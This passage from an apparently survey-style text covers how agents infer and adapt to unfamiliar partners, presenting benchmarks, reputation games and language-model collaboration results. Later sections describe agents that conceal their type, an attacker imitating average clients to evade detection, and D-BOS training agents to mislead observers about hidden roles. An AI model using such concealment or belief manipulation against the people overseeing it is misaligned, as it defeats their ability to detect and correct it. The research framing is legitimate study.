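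The test was less reliable for agents that adapt to each other. In the 78 games that Albrecht and colleagues also used to study priors, it usually accepted correct types but rejected incorrect ones only some of the time, again because some types differ only in situations that never arise during play. Accuracy improved when the controlled agent acted at random, especially against opponents built from decision trees. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically.

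A passed test is therefore much weaker evidence than a failed one, particularly if the agent has played the same way throughout. Albrecht and colleagues advise combining the result with other evidence.

### Wider type sets and safe policies

Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a catch-all type, which learns to predict the other agent from its past moves. If the catch-all eventually learns the correct behaviour, the type set cannot remain critical. In the opening example, the catch-all could estimate the chance of Left as (Left moves + 1) / (rounds + 2). Suppose the agent starts with a 1% belief in the catch-all and splits the rest equally between the other two types. If 60% of the other agent's moves are Left, the belief in the catch-all rises to 14% after 10 rounds, 73% after 20 and 98% after 30. By round 20, the agent has returned to action c.

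A catch-all can learn only the patterns it can represent. This one would predict Left about half the time against an opponent that strictly alternates, however long they played. A model that also tracked the previous move would soon learn the alternation, but Nachbar's proof shows that for any model, there is some opponent that defeats it.

Another remedy is to give each type an adjustable parameter, so that one type covers a range of behaviour. The agent then has to infer the parameter from its history. The formula in the example performs this inference for a type that plays Left with an unknown but constant probability, if all values of that probability are equally likely at first.

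Such a range can still leave out another learner. Foster and Young describe two players in matching pennies who each believe the other plays Heads with a constant but unknown probability. Each player's updated belief almost always makes one side look slightly better, so the player shows that side for certain, and neither behaves as the other assumes. Adding types or using more complex ones also makes evaluation slower, because the agent must compute every type's prediction at every step.

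If the test keeps rejecting the available types, the agent can fall back on a maximin policy, which has the best worst-case return. In the opening example this is c, which yields 4 against anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma it is constant defection, which guarantees at least 0 but gives up any chance of lasting cooperation.

With a teammate, even the best guarantee may be poor. In the rescue game with a lamp over the right-hand door, rescuer 1's best guarantee is an average of −12.5, which it gets by going right one time in four. If the two kinds of partner were equally likely, it would average −5 by always going right. A designer who expects to use the safe policy often may therefore do better to improve the type set instead.

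## How trained agents fare with partners they have never met

Most trained agents learn by playing with a population of partners, which in effect serves in place of an explicit list of types. If a new partner is unlike any partner in that population, the agent may have learned no suitable response.

### How training partners are made

The simplest method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), runs the same learning program several times from different random starting points and saves copies of each policy along the way. Jing and colleagues saved five copies from each of ten runs, giving 50 candidate partners. The copies range from clumsy early ones to skilled late ones, and different runs may settle on different conventions. However, each run reaches a given convention only as often as ordinary training does. If 95% of training runs in the matching game end with both agents always playing Left, there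 is about a 60% chance that none of the ten runs will learn the Right convention.

Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv) deliberately searches for such conventions. It trains each partner alongside a best response, and rewards the partner for scoring well with that response and badly with the responses trained for other partners. Jing and colleagues weight the matched score by 2 and each mismatched score by −0.5. In one round of the matching game, two partners that both play Left would each get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If one plays Left and the other Right, each gets 2, so training favors the more varied pair.

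This objective can also reward sabotage: a partner could open with a secret signal and then play badly with anyone who fails to answer it. CoMeDi (Cooperative Mixed-Play Diversity) tries to prevent this by also rewarding partners for cooperating in situations where two conventions are mixed.

Each method's objective implies an assumption about the partners the agent will meet later:

| Method | Partners it produces | Implied assumption about later partners |
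| --- | --- | --- |
| FCP | Copies from separate runs at several stages of training | They resemble agents that learned independently |
| BRDiv | Partners that do well only with their own best responses | They differ in ways that call for different responses |
| LBRDiv, an extension of BRDiv | A "minimum coverage set": a small group, each needing a clearly different response | A few well-chosen responses cover what the agent will need |
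| CoMeDi | One new partner at a time, incompatible with earlier ones but cooperative in mixed play | They may follow other conventions but do not sabotage the task |
| ROTATE | Partners with which the current agent has high regret, produced in alternation with further training | The agent's present weaknesses show which partners matter |

Except for FCP's early copies, the training partners in these methods are meant to play well with at least one other agent, so they do not prepare an agent for someone who is bad at the task.

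### A cooking test with unfamiliar partners

Jing and colleagues' benchmark, ICRL4AHT, tests in-context adaptation, in which an agent changes its behaviour using only its history, with its network fixed. In the benchmark's game, two cooks share a kitchen, and each sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 steps, then plate the soup and deliver it. A correct dish adds 20 points to the score, and a wrong one subtracts 20. After each correct delivery, the game draws a new recipe. In some kitchens, a cook must press a button to see the recipe, and each press subtracts 5 points.

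The 80 training partners for each kitchen came from FCP, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi. Jing and colleagues kept only candidates that had averaged more than 20 points, which removed the weakest ones. The test partners followed hand-written rules, with five versions of each of four kinds:

- **Recipe-aware** partners do little on their own.
- **Territorial** partners mostly stay in one part of the kitchen.
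- **Assembly-line** partners specialise in one stage of the work, such as fetching ingredients.
- **Greedy** partners do whatever currently looks most useful and can finish dishes alone.

Hand-written and trained partners typically chose different actions in more than half of the situations sampled.

The benchmark mainly tests two methods, both of which train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In Algorithm Distillation (AD), a reinforcement learning program first learns from scratch with one partner, and the transformer then learns to predict the program's actions from the record of that learning. The aim is for the transformer to learn how the program improves and to improve the same way with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) instead sees past play with a partner and learns to predict what an agent fully trained with that partner would do.

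Each method then played 100 episodes with every test partner. One track used six kitchens from training, and the other used two new kitchens. These were the average scores:

| Test | AD | DPT | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New partners, six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| – "demo wide" kitchen only | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| – "test wide" kitchen only | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| New partners, two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

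Neither method did much better than random actions with new partners in familiar kitchens, and both did worse on average in new kitchens. Scores for both methods also changed little between the first 20 episodes and the last 20 in both tracks.

Four of the six familiar kitchens barely tested the two methods, which the averages hide. In those four, both methods scored 0 with every recipe-aware or territorial partner and 40 with every greedy one. Random actions scored between 35 and 40 with greedy partners there, so those partners must have done nearly all the work. The two methods failed most clearly in "test wide", where ingredients are spread out and the cooks often get in each other's way. Both methods lost points there with every kind of partner, probably by delivering wrong dishes.

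Jing and colleagues looked for simple explanations, including that the agent's memory was too short. The standard memory of 500 steps covers only five episodes. In "test wide", increasing the memory to 2,000 steps raised DPT's score from −15.9 to −8.7 but lowered AD's from −7.9 to −8.8. Increasing it to 10,000 steps, enough for all 100 episodes, brought only modest further gains.

Another possible explanation was that the agent could not always see what its partner did. Giving it the partner's actions had mixed effects:

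| Kitchen | AD without / with partner's actions | DPT without / with partner's actions | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Test wide" | −7.9 / −3.6 | −15.9 / −11.8 | 0.0 |
| "Demo wide" | 5.5 / 6.7 | 9.1 / 9.4 | 0.2 |
| "Cramped down" (new kitchen) | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 1.4 | 4.3 |

Larger networks, more training and a different kind of memory also made little difference. Scores were somewhat better with unfamiliar partners trained by reinforcement learning but still did not clearly improve during play, so the unusual hand-written partners cannot be the whole explanation.

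These results are good evidence against AD and DPT in this game, but not against in-context adaptation in general. Both methods learn from recorded data, so they never practise with partners. DPT also copies an expert that has already trained with the partner, which can produce the imitation gap. A third method, AMAGO-Offline, used the same recordings but learned to maximise reward instead of copying actions. It scored 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones. An agent that practises with many partners by trial and error, as LIAM does, might do better.

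Learning from recorded games may not be the main obstacle. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PADiff*, also trained an agent on recorded games. They used a diffusion model, which builds each action by gradually refining random noise, so the policy can represent several good ways of cooperating at once. They report an average gain of 35.25% over other methods in three cooperative games. However, their agent sees the whole state, so it is unclear whether the same approach would work in Jing and colleagues' kitchens.

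### Telling adaptation from general skill

A high average score can come from skill at the task, a capable partner or adaptation to that partner. In the ten-round matching game, if nine out of ten partners are the type that plays Left, always playing Left averages 9, while starting with Left and then copying the partner averages 9.9. But if the copying agent accidentally makes the wrong move 10% of the time, its average falls to 8.92, and a ranking by average score would place it below the agent that never adapts.

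Improvement during play is more direct evidence that an agent is learning about its partner, but it can also mislead. An agent may recognise its partner within the first episode and show no improvement after that. It may also improve with any partner because it is still learning the layout of the kitchen. A better test would replace the agent's history with one from a different partner in the same kitchen. If the agent uses what it has learned about its partner, its score should fall.

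A low score is also ambiguous. Jing and colleagues cite earlier criticism that standard benchmarks do not separate an agent's ability to coordinate from the effect of unfamiliar situations. A new partner may leave pots and plates where the agent never saw them during training, and the agent may then play badly even if it has judged its partner correctly.

To allow for differences in the partners' skill, *JaxAHT* divides the agent's return by that of a best response to the same partner:

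normalised return = J(π, ρ) / J(BR(ρ), ρ)

The weakness of this measure is that nobody knows the exact best response in a large game. *JaxAHT* mostly estimated the best response's return by training one agent with each partner, then taking the highest return any of these agents achieved with a given partner. Agents trained with a variety of partners sometimes beat these estimates. If the true best return is 100 and the estimate is 80, an agent that earns 72 appears to reach 90% of the maximum when it really reaches 72%. The study raised its estimates to match the best returns seen, but they could still be too low.

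A test also needs partners that require different responses. *JaxAHT* checked this by pairing each test partner with the responses trained for the others. Responses generally did best with the partners they were trained for, but some also did well with others, especially those of the same kind.

### When modelling the partner helps

*JaxAHT* used this measure to compare methods on two sizes of level-based foraging, two kitchens and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Each method had a fixed training budget. The study tried up to 140 settings per method and compared them using a separate set of partners. The test partners included hand-written programs, trained agents and, in some games, policies based on human play.

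ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest methods of producing partners overall, and each came first on at least one task. FCP's success is surprising because later methods were designed to overcome the limited variety of its partners. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less carefully than it did. However, some test partners came from CoMeDi or from independent training similar to FCP's, which may have helped those two methods.

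The study also tested whether an agent benefits from an explicit model of its partner. It compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with LIAM and with MeLIBA, which learns to infer information about a partner by interacting with it. All three agents had memory. Modelling the partner gave little or no benefit in foraging, and LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO in Hanabi. In the kitchens, MeLIBA did much better than the other two.

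*JaxAHT* attributes the difference to roles. In the kitchens, if one cook carries onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best response depends heavily on the partner. In the other games, an agent with memory may learn enough about its partner without a separate model, and the extra training objective may interfere with learning. The benchmark results fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

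A model of the partner is also less useful if the agent already has the same information from another source. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* tested this in a foraging game with apples, oranges and plums. Each agent wants only some kinds of fruit, and the controlled agent sees a noisy signal of what its partner wants.

The agent first learns from recordings how to reach each goal, then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue. It chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, though it often worked alone when cooperation would have brought a higher return. Also training it to predict its partner's actions raised its average return by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal.

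These averages come from 20 training runs, so they are good evidence for this game. However, both agents saw the whole grid, and the partners differed in their goals, not in how they pursued them. The results therefore do not show how the agent would do with a partner that plays in an unfamiliar way.

### Learning what a partner can do

An agent that meets the same partner in several tasks can learn facts that remain useful when the task changes. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, focus on what a partner is able to do, such as chop vegetables or carry plates. Their method needs no training population. After each task, it works as follows:

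1. Draw 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities.
2. For each list, plan how the two agents would have done the task together.
3. Keep the lists whose plans are close to what happened.
4. Treat an ability as present if it appears in more than half of the lists kept so far, and plan the next task accordingly.

In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. The partner could overrule the agent when their plans conflicted. This happened for about 75% of actions at first, but later for less than 30% with a capable partner and less than 5% with a less capable one.

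In a cooking game with ten possible abilities, the method was wrong about roughly two of them after five tasks. It gave the partner fewer jobs the partner could not do, but the share of overruled actions barely changed for two of the three types of partner. Many plans worked equally well in this game, so knowing the partner's abilities was not enough to predict its actions.

People were harder to model. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games played by 15 participants whose abilities they had restricted in the same three ways. The original method got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, often because no simulated plan resembled what the person had done. Comparing each game with many different plans reduced the error rate to between 27% and 39%.

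That is still a weak result. Two of the three types lack three of the ten abilities, so assuming these partners were fully capable would be wrong about 30% of the time. The improved method was wrong 29% and 27% of the time for those types. The study analysed the human games only after they were played, so it does not show whether people would work better with an agent that used these estimates. In both games, the agent also saw the full state, which makes the problem easier than in Jing and colleagues' kitchens.

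### Language-model agents

Language models can talk to an unfamiliar partner, so they can agree on a convention instead of inferring it from actions. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 models do this. Two models must find a path through a 6 × 6 maze and agree on every move. Each has a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden. They can communicate however they like.

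To separate collaboration from general skill, the study also tests models alone, with either the full map or both partial maps. Most models at least partly solved the maze alone, and about half were nearly perfect with the full map. Nearly all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves. The drop was often especially large for smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

Some failures came from conventions that neither model stated. In one game, a model gave positions as row and column, while its copy read them as column and row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mistake was not immediately obvious. Two copies of a model can therefore misunderstand each other even with the same policy.

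Results depended heavily on which model spoke first. Davidson and colleagues scored each pair by the share of the distance to the goal it covered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The second speaker often copied the first one's way of describing the maze, even when the first was the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the results when two weaker models played the rest of the game.

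The models did worse together than alone in the same maze, which is strong evidence of a separate weakness in collaboration. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the drop may be very different in size for the much stronger models of late 2026.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small open-weight language models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, treat generous and extortionate opponents differently. Each model plays 50 games of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against each of four fixed opponents, two generous and two extortionate. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

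Each opponent cooperates with a probability that depends on both players' last moves. Generous opponents help sustain cooperation, while extortionate ones cooperate just often enough to profit from the other player's cooperation. The main measure is how much more often the model cooperates with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. A second measure is how much less often it cooperates after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

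Jung and colleagues found that models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with opponents who exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined cooperation. Reminding them to maximise their total over all rounds made several of them more likely to reciprocate cooperation. Some of their failures therefore seem to come from how they interpreted the task, not from an inability to cooperate.

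The main measure doesn't necessarily show that a model has recognised its opponent's type. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate more with generous opponents just by copying their moves. Treating generous and extortionate opponents alike can also maximise the model's score. Suppose an extortionate opponent ensures that its average gain over mutual defection is three times the model's. In a long game, a model that always cooperates then averages about 1.91 points per round, and its opponent about 3.73. If the model always defects, both average 1. Retaliating against such a fixed opponent may resemble human behaviour, but it lowers the model's score.

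## Other agents who conceal their type or draw inferences themselves

The fixed opponents in these experiments gain or lose nothing by being recognised. Recognition often matters to a rival or negotiating partner, because the controlled agent will treat it differently once its type is known. It may therefore choose its actions partly to influence the agent's beliefs, while also drawing inferences about the agent.

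### Pooling and separating

In the earlier example, a firm must decide whether to fight a newcomer. Fighting earns the firm −1 against a strong newcomer and 2 against a weak one, and giving way earns 1 in either case. In this version, the newcomer first chooses a large or a small launch, and the firm sees the launch before deciding. Strong newcomers always choose a large launch. Weak ones would prefer a small launch if the firm responded the same way to both.

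If weak newcomers launch small, the types separate (act differently), so the firm can identify the weak ones and fights them. If weak newcomers launch large as well, the types pool (act alike), and the firm learns nothing from the launch. When 60% of newcomers are strong, the firm then gives way to everyone, so a weak newcomer gains from pooling if a fight would cost it more than the larger launch does.

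Imitation works less well when few newcomers are strong. If only 20% are strong and every weak newcomer makes a large launch, fighting earns the firm 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 on average, so it fights every large launch. In equilibrium, half of the weak newcomers imitate the strong ones. Strong newcomers then make one third of large launches (0.2 out of 0.2 + 0.4), so fighting and giving way are equally good for the firm. The firm gives way just often enough to make weak newcomers indifferent between the two launches.

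Bayes' rule still applies here, but the agent needs the right probabilities to put into it. An agent that assumes weak newcomers always launch small will take every large launch as proof that the newcomer is strong. Each type's behavior depends on how it expects the agent to react, so a list of fixed policies can become wrong when the agent changes its own policy. Types can look alike without any intent to deceive, but those that look alike on purpose do so only as long as it benefits them.

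### Imitating a committed type

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* how long such imitation can last. If both players are known to be ordinary, meaning that each maximises its own total payoff, both defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to round 1.

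Now suppose the controlled agent thinks that the other agent may be a committed tit-for-tat player, with a small probability q, and is otherwise ordinary. With payoffs of 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone, the argument runs as follows when n rounds remain:

1. If an ordinary player does something tit-for-tat would never do, it gives itself away. Both sides then defect for the rest of the game and earn 0.
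2. If the controlled agent has just cooperated, it can go on cooperating until the other agent defects. This earns n against tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 against an ordinary player, so it is worth at least qn − 1. If the agent has just defected, it can still secure q(n − 1) − 2.
3. An ordinary player that imitates tit-for-tat ends up at most 3 points behind the controlled agent. It can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 5.
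4. If the ordinary player defects after the agent has cooperated, it earns at most 2 in total. If it cooperates, it earns at least −1 now and q(n − 2) − 5 later. Cooperating is better whenever n is more than 2 + 8/q.

With q = 0.1, an ordinary player imitates tit-for-tat perfectly while more than 82 rounds remain, however long the game is. The controlled agent may still defect early in some equilibria. Kreps and colleagues prove that neither player defects while more than 83 rounds remain if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. In such an equilibrium, a 1,000-round game has at least 917 rounds of cooperation.

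The controlled agent's belief stays at exactly 0.1 through those 917 rounds, because both types would have played them identically. An agent that expected either tit-for-tat or a constant defector would have been sure of tit-for-tat after one round.

The 83 rounds are only an upper limit on the final phase. Even if the other agent were certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defection in the last 11 rounds, although the best response is to defect only in the last one. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) tested the theory on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

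The final phase is easier to work out in the chain-store game, which Wolitzky (2024) uses to introduce the subject in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. A chain faces possible entrants one at a time, and each sees what happened to the earlier ones. The chain earns 2 if an entrant stays out, 0 if it gives way to the entrant and −1 if it fights. Suppose an entrant gains 1 if the chain gives way and loses 1 in a fight, so it stays out if a fight is more likely than not. The chain has a 0.01 probability of being a tough type that always fights.

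- **Last entrant:** An ordinary chain has no reason to fight, so the entrant stays out only if it thinks the chain is tough with probability above 1/2.
- **Second-to-last entrant:** An ordinary chain now sometimes fights to preserve its reputation. It does so just often enough that a fight would raise the belief in the tough type to 1/2. The total chance of a fight is then twice the current belief, so a belief above 1/4 is enough to deter entry.
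- **Earlier entrants:** The threshold halves with each additional entrant still to come. With seven left it is 1/128, which is below 0.01.

Only the last six entrants therefore have any reason to enter, whether the series has 20 entrants or 1,000.

These results depend on which committed type the players consider possible. A small chance that the chain always gives way would change nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kreps and colleagues show that doubt about how one player values the outcomes of a single round does not produce cooperation. Wolitzky describes a more general 1986 result by Fudenberg and Maskin. If the committed type is suitably chosen, a long game can have an equilibrium with almost any average payoffs that are better for both players than those of a one-round equilibrium. A designer who gets the rare types wrong may therefore also mispredict how the ordinary types behave.

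### What a patient player can secure

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that depends much less on the list of types. One long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents, who each play once and see all earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to commit to publicly. The opponents must assign some positive probability μ* to a type that always takes this action, but they may also consider any number of other types.

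Suppose each opponent responds as the player wants if it expects the Stackelberg action with probability above c. Whenever an opponent expects it with probability c or less and the player takes it anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in the committed type by at least 1/c. A belief cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most κ = ln μ* / ln c times. In the form that Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives, the player's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least

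γ^κ · u* + (1 − γ^κ) · u_min

Here u* is the payoff when opponents respond to the Stackelberg action as the player wants, and u_min is the worst payoff the action can give in one round. In the chain-store game, c is 1/2 and μ* is 0.01, so the chain needs at most six fights. With u* = 2 and u_min = −1, it can secure 0.59 per round if its discount factor γ is 0.9, 1.82 if γ is 0.99, and 1.98 if γ is 0.999.

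Wolitzky points out that the player only has to convince others that it will take the action, not that it is the committed type.

The guarantee weakens or disappears in several situations:

- **Opponents never see the relevant action.** A seller cannot build a reputation for honesty if nobody buys. Levine and Fudenberg modify the bound for games with moves in sequence, where different strategies can produce identical observations.
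- **The game may end early.** *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which a player's action can end the relationship for good, such as a currency attack that topples a central bank. Play may then stop before the player has had time to convince anyone.
- **The opponent also plays for the long run.** It may suspect that the player will turn on it as soon as it responds as the player wants. The player's past actions cannot disprove this, because the opponent has not yet responded that way.

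Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that limits how long a player can hide its type when opponents see only noisy signals of its actions. Once the opponents trust the player, a single bad signal hardly changes their minds, so an ordinary player can profit by cheating occasionally. But if the signals are informative enough to distinguish the player's strategies over time, the opponents eventually learn that it is not committed. This is consistent with the payoff bound, because a player with a fixed discount factor cares little about what happens that late.

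### Hiding among average players

A hostile agent can also hide by imitating harmless ones. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who wants to overload a server while looking like a normal client. In the game, player 1, the hostile agent, must reach one of a set of winning states with certainty, whatever player 2 does. Both players see the state and each other's past actions, and both know the policy of an "average player", which represents harmless behaviour.

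The cost of winning is the amount of evidence that player 1 gives away. If P₁ is the probability of a complete course of play x when player 1 is hostile, and P_avg is its probability with an average player in the same position, this cost is

D = Σₓ P₁(x) · ln[ P₁(x) / P_avg(x) ]

D is the expected evidence, in nats, that player 1 is not an average player. Player 1 tries to minimize D, and player 2 tries to maximize it. A move that an average player would never make can reveal player 1 for certain, so D is infinite if player 1 makes such a move with any positive probability.

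Karabag and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if player 1 has a policy that is sure to win using only moves an average player might also make. Each player then has an equilibrium policy that depends only on the current state, and a standard planning method can compute it.

A player that conceals its type must still reveal some information to win. If an average player would win by accident with probability w, a player that always wins reveals at least ln(1/w) nats per game. At w = 0.1, this is 2.3 nats, so four games provide evidence of at least 10,000 to 1 on average. Player 1 can reveal less if player 2 does not play its equilibrium policy. The calculation also requires player 2 to know how an average player behaves, which an agent facing unfamiliar partners may not know.

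### Beliefs about beliefs

If the other agent also draws inferences, its next action depends on what it believes about the controlled agent, so that belief is part of its type. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build this into the interactive POMDP, where the hidden state contains the state of the world and a model of the other agent. If the other agent reasons, the model includes its current belief, what it can do and observe, how it thinks the world works and what it wants.

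The belief update works as before, except that the controlled agent must also work out how each type's observations would have changed that type's own belief. But the other agent's belief may be about the controlled agent's belief, and so on without end. An exact calculation is then impossible in general, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the sequence off at a chosen level:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise.
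- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents.
- A level-2 agent has beliefs about agents of levels 0 and 1, and so on.

If the agent considers M models at each level, reasoning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l single-agent planning problems. With ten models per level, level 3 requires solving about a thousand, each of which may be very hard.

Because of the cut-off, the agent cannot represent opponents who reason at its own level or above. In the launch example, a weak level-0 newcomer ignores the firm's reaction and launches small. A level-1 firm therefore takes a large launch as proof of strength and gives way. A weak level-2 newcomer foresees this and launches large. If 20% of newcomers are strong and all the weak ones reason at level 2, the firm earns 1 from each newcomer when it could earn 1.4 by fighting. A level-3 firm would recognize that weak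 newcomers were imitating strong ones.

Beliefs about what the other player knows can matter even when both players know the relevant fact. In one of Kreps and colleagues' examples, the controlled agent knows that the other agent is not a tit-for-tat player, but the other agent is not sure that the controlled agent knows this. The other agent therefore imitates tit-for-tat, and the controlled agent pretends to be deceived, because cooperation benefits both of them until near the end of the game. The same happens if the doubt is one level higher. An agent that ignored these higher levels could defect from the start and lose nearly all the gains from cooperation.

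In *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types*, Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi use limited levels of reasoning to analyse all the players together, rather than from one agent's point of view as in an interactive POMDP. They look for an equilibrium in which every type's strategy is a best response to the others. Players see the current state and each other's last action, but not each other's types. Each strategy must also be simple enough for the other players' types to reason about. Sometimes no best response meets this requirement, and then the game has no equilibrium of this kind.

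The other obstacle is computation time, which grows quickly with the number of types. In a five-step problem where two agents share a communication channel, finding one equilibrium took 1.56 seconds with 16 level-1 types, 31 seconds with 36, and over a day with 64. Merging types that behave identically reduced the 64 types to 25 and the time to 53 minutes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that low levels may be realistic for human players, since experiments suggest that people often reason only a few levels deep about each other's beliefs.

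### When both sides infer through noise

Mahadew and Shock found in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (August 2026) that the ability to tell accidents from hostility can fail to improve cooperation as expected when both players make such inferences. They used an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's intended action flips with probability ε. The payoffs are 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

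The inferring agent knows ε and treats both players' intentions as hidden. It learns how its opponent reacts by counting, and it chooses actions both for their payoffs and for what they will reveal. Suppose it currently expects the opponent to intend cooperation with probability p. After it sees a defection, the probability that this was an accident is

εp / [ εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p) ]

This is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. After 500 rounds between two such agents, the average p following mutual cooperation was 0.954 at ε = 0.05, 0.907 at 0.10 and 0.761 at 0.15. The chance that a defection was accidental was therefore about 52% in the first two cases but 36% in the third.

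When an agent mistakes an accidental defection for a deliberate one, it starts to defect on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises the hostility and retaliates. Both treat these rounds as evidence of how the other behaves, which lowers p and makes the next accident harder to forgive. One accident can therefore lead to lasting retaliation, even though both agents judge each other's later intentions correctly.

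The table shows how often both players actually cooperated. The highest possible rate is (1 − ε)², because some actions flip even if both players always mean to cooperate. The figures for two inferring agents come from the main experiment and are averages over 30 runs of 5,000 rounds each. Those for tit-for-tat come from five shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to tune the agent.

| Chance of a flip | Highest possible rate | Two inferring agents | Two inferring agents that start out expecting reciprocity | Inferring agent with tit-for-tat |
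| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

A tit-for-tat opponent dampens the spiral because it has no beliefs to revise. It retaliates against a defection but returns to cooperation once the agent cooperates, unless another accident occurs. Its rule stays the same, so the agent's counts settle. Cooperation with tit-for-tat still falls as noise increases, since tit-for-tat copies accidental defections too, but it falls more gradually. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.15, the cooperation rate was 0.37 for two inferring agents and 0.38 for an inferring agent with tit-for-tat, so the benefit of a fixed opponent is clearer from the mechanism than from these rates.

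A good prior can prevent the collapse. The standard agents gave every reaction the same initial weight. At ε = 0.15, agents that instead began by expecting reciprocity cooperated in 71% of rounds, almost the highest possible rate, while those that began by expecting defection cooperated in 14%. Mahadew and Shock suggest letting agents forget old evidence so that trust can recover after a bad period, but they did not test this. Their agents also assume that the opponent follows a fixed rule, which is false when both are learning.

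### Acting on what others believe

An agent can also choose actions to influence other agents' beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, May 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method that trains agents to do this in games with hidden roles. D-BOS is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change other agents' behaviour. Related methods can extort agents that adapt in context, but D-BOS influences agents through their beliefs about roles.

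The agent estimates what an observer will conclude from its action by applying Bayes' rule from the observer's side, using the probability that its own policy for each role assigns to that action. During training, D-BOS chains k of these updates. A critic network estimates how much reward will follow from the resulting beliefs, and training makes actions more likely when they lead to beliefs with higher estimated reward. The method has no separate reward for deception, but the agent learns to hide its role when hiding increases its reward and to reveal it when others need to know it.

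Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with the standard method PPO and with an earlier method, BBM, which adds a reward for actions that hide the agent's role. They used three games:

- **Avalon:** Two spies try to sabotage the missions of three other players without being discovered. The shaping agent has to mislead some players and coordinate with others.
- **Rescue-the-General:** On a map that each player sees only in part, one agent tries to kill a general before four others can rescue him.
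- **Coin game:** The shaping agent collects coins alongside three observers, and its role, selfish or altruistic, changes often.

| Method | Avalon: win rate | Rescue-the-General: win rate | Coin game: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.343 | 0.101 | −4.96 |
| BBM | 0.243 | 0.047 | −5.31 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.363 | 0.185 | −5.00 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.423 | 0.205 | −5.01 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.413 | 0.066 | −4.23 |
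| D-BOS, 1 step, separate estimate of each observer's view | 0.557 | – | – |

Always rewarding concealment did worse than no shaping in every game. Sane and colleagues think that an agent trained this way is so unnaturally cautious that observers notice. The best result came in Avalon, when the agent estimated each observer's view separately instead of using its own view as a stand-in. The gain over PPO there, from 0.343 to 0.557, is large compared with the standard errors of 0.03 and 0.05. In the other two games, the best D-BOS scores varied so much between runs that the improvements may be due to chance.

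Looking further ahead does not always help, because errors in the estimated beliefs build up. Sane and colleagues prove that the error after k steps is at most proportional to k, and accumulated error may explain the poor result with five steps in Rescue-the-General. They tested D-BOS only against opponents that had trained alongside it. An unfamiliar observer may interpret the same action differently, so the agent could mislead an ally or reveal itself to an enemy.

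## What changes when identity is revealed

A controlled agent meets a partner that is either gullible or watchful, with equal probability. The partner knows its own type and chooses In or Out. If it chooses Out, both receive 0. If it chooses In, the agent either shares or takes. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| Agent's choice | Gullible partner | Watchful partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
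| Share | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Take | 2, −1 | −1, 0 |

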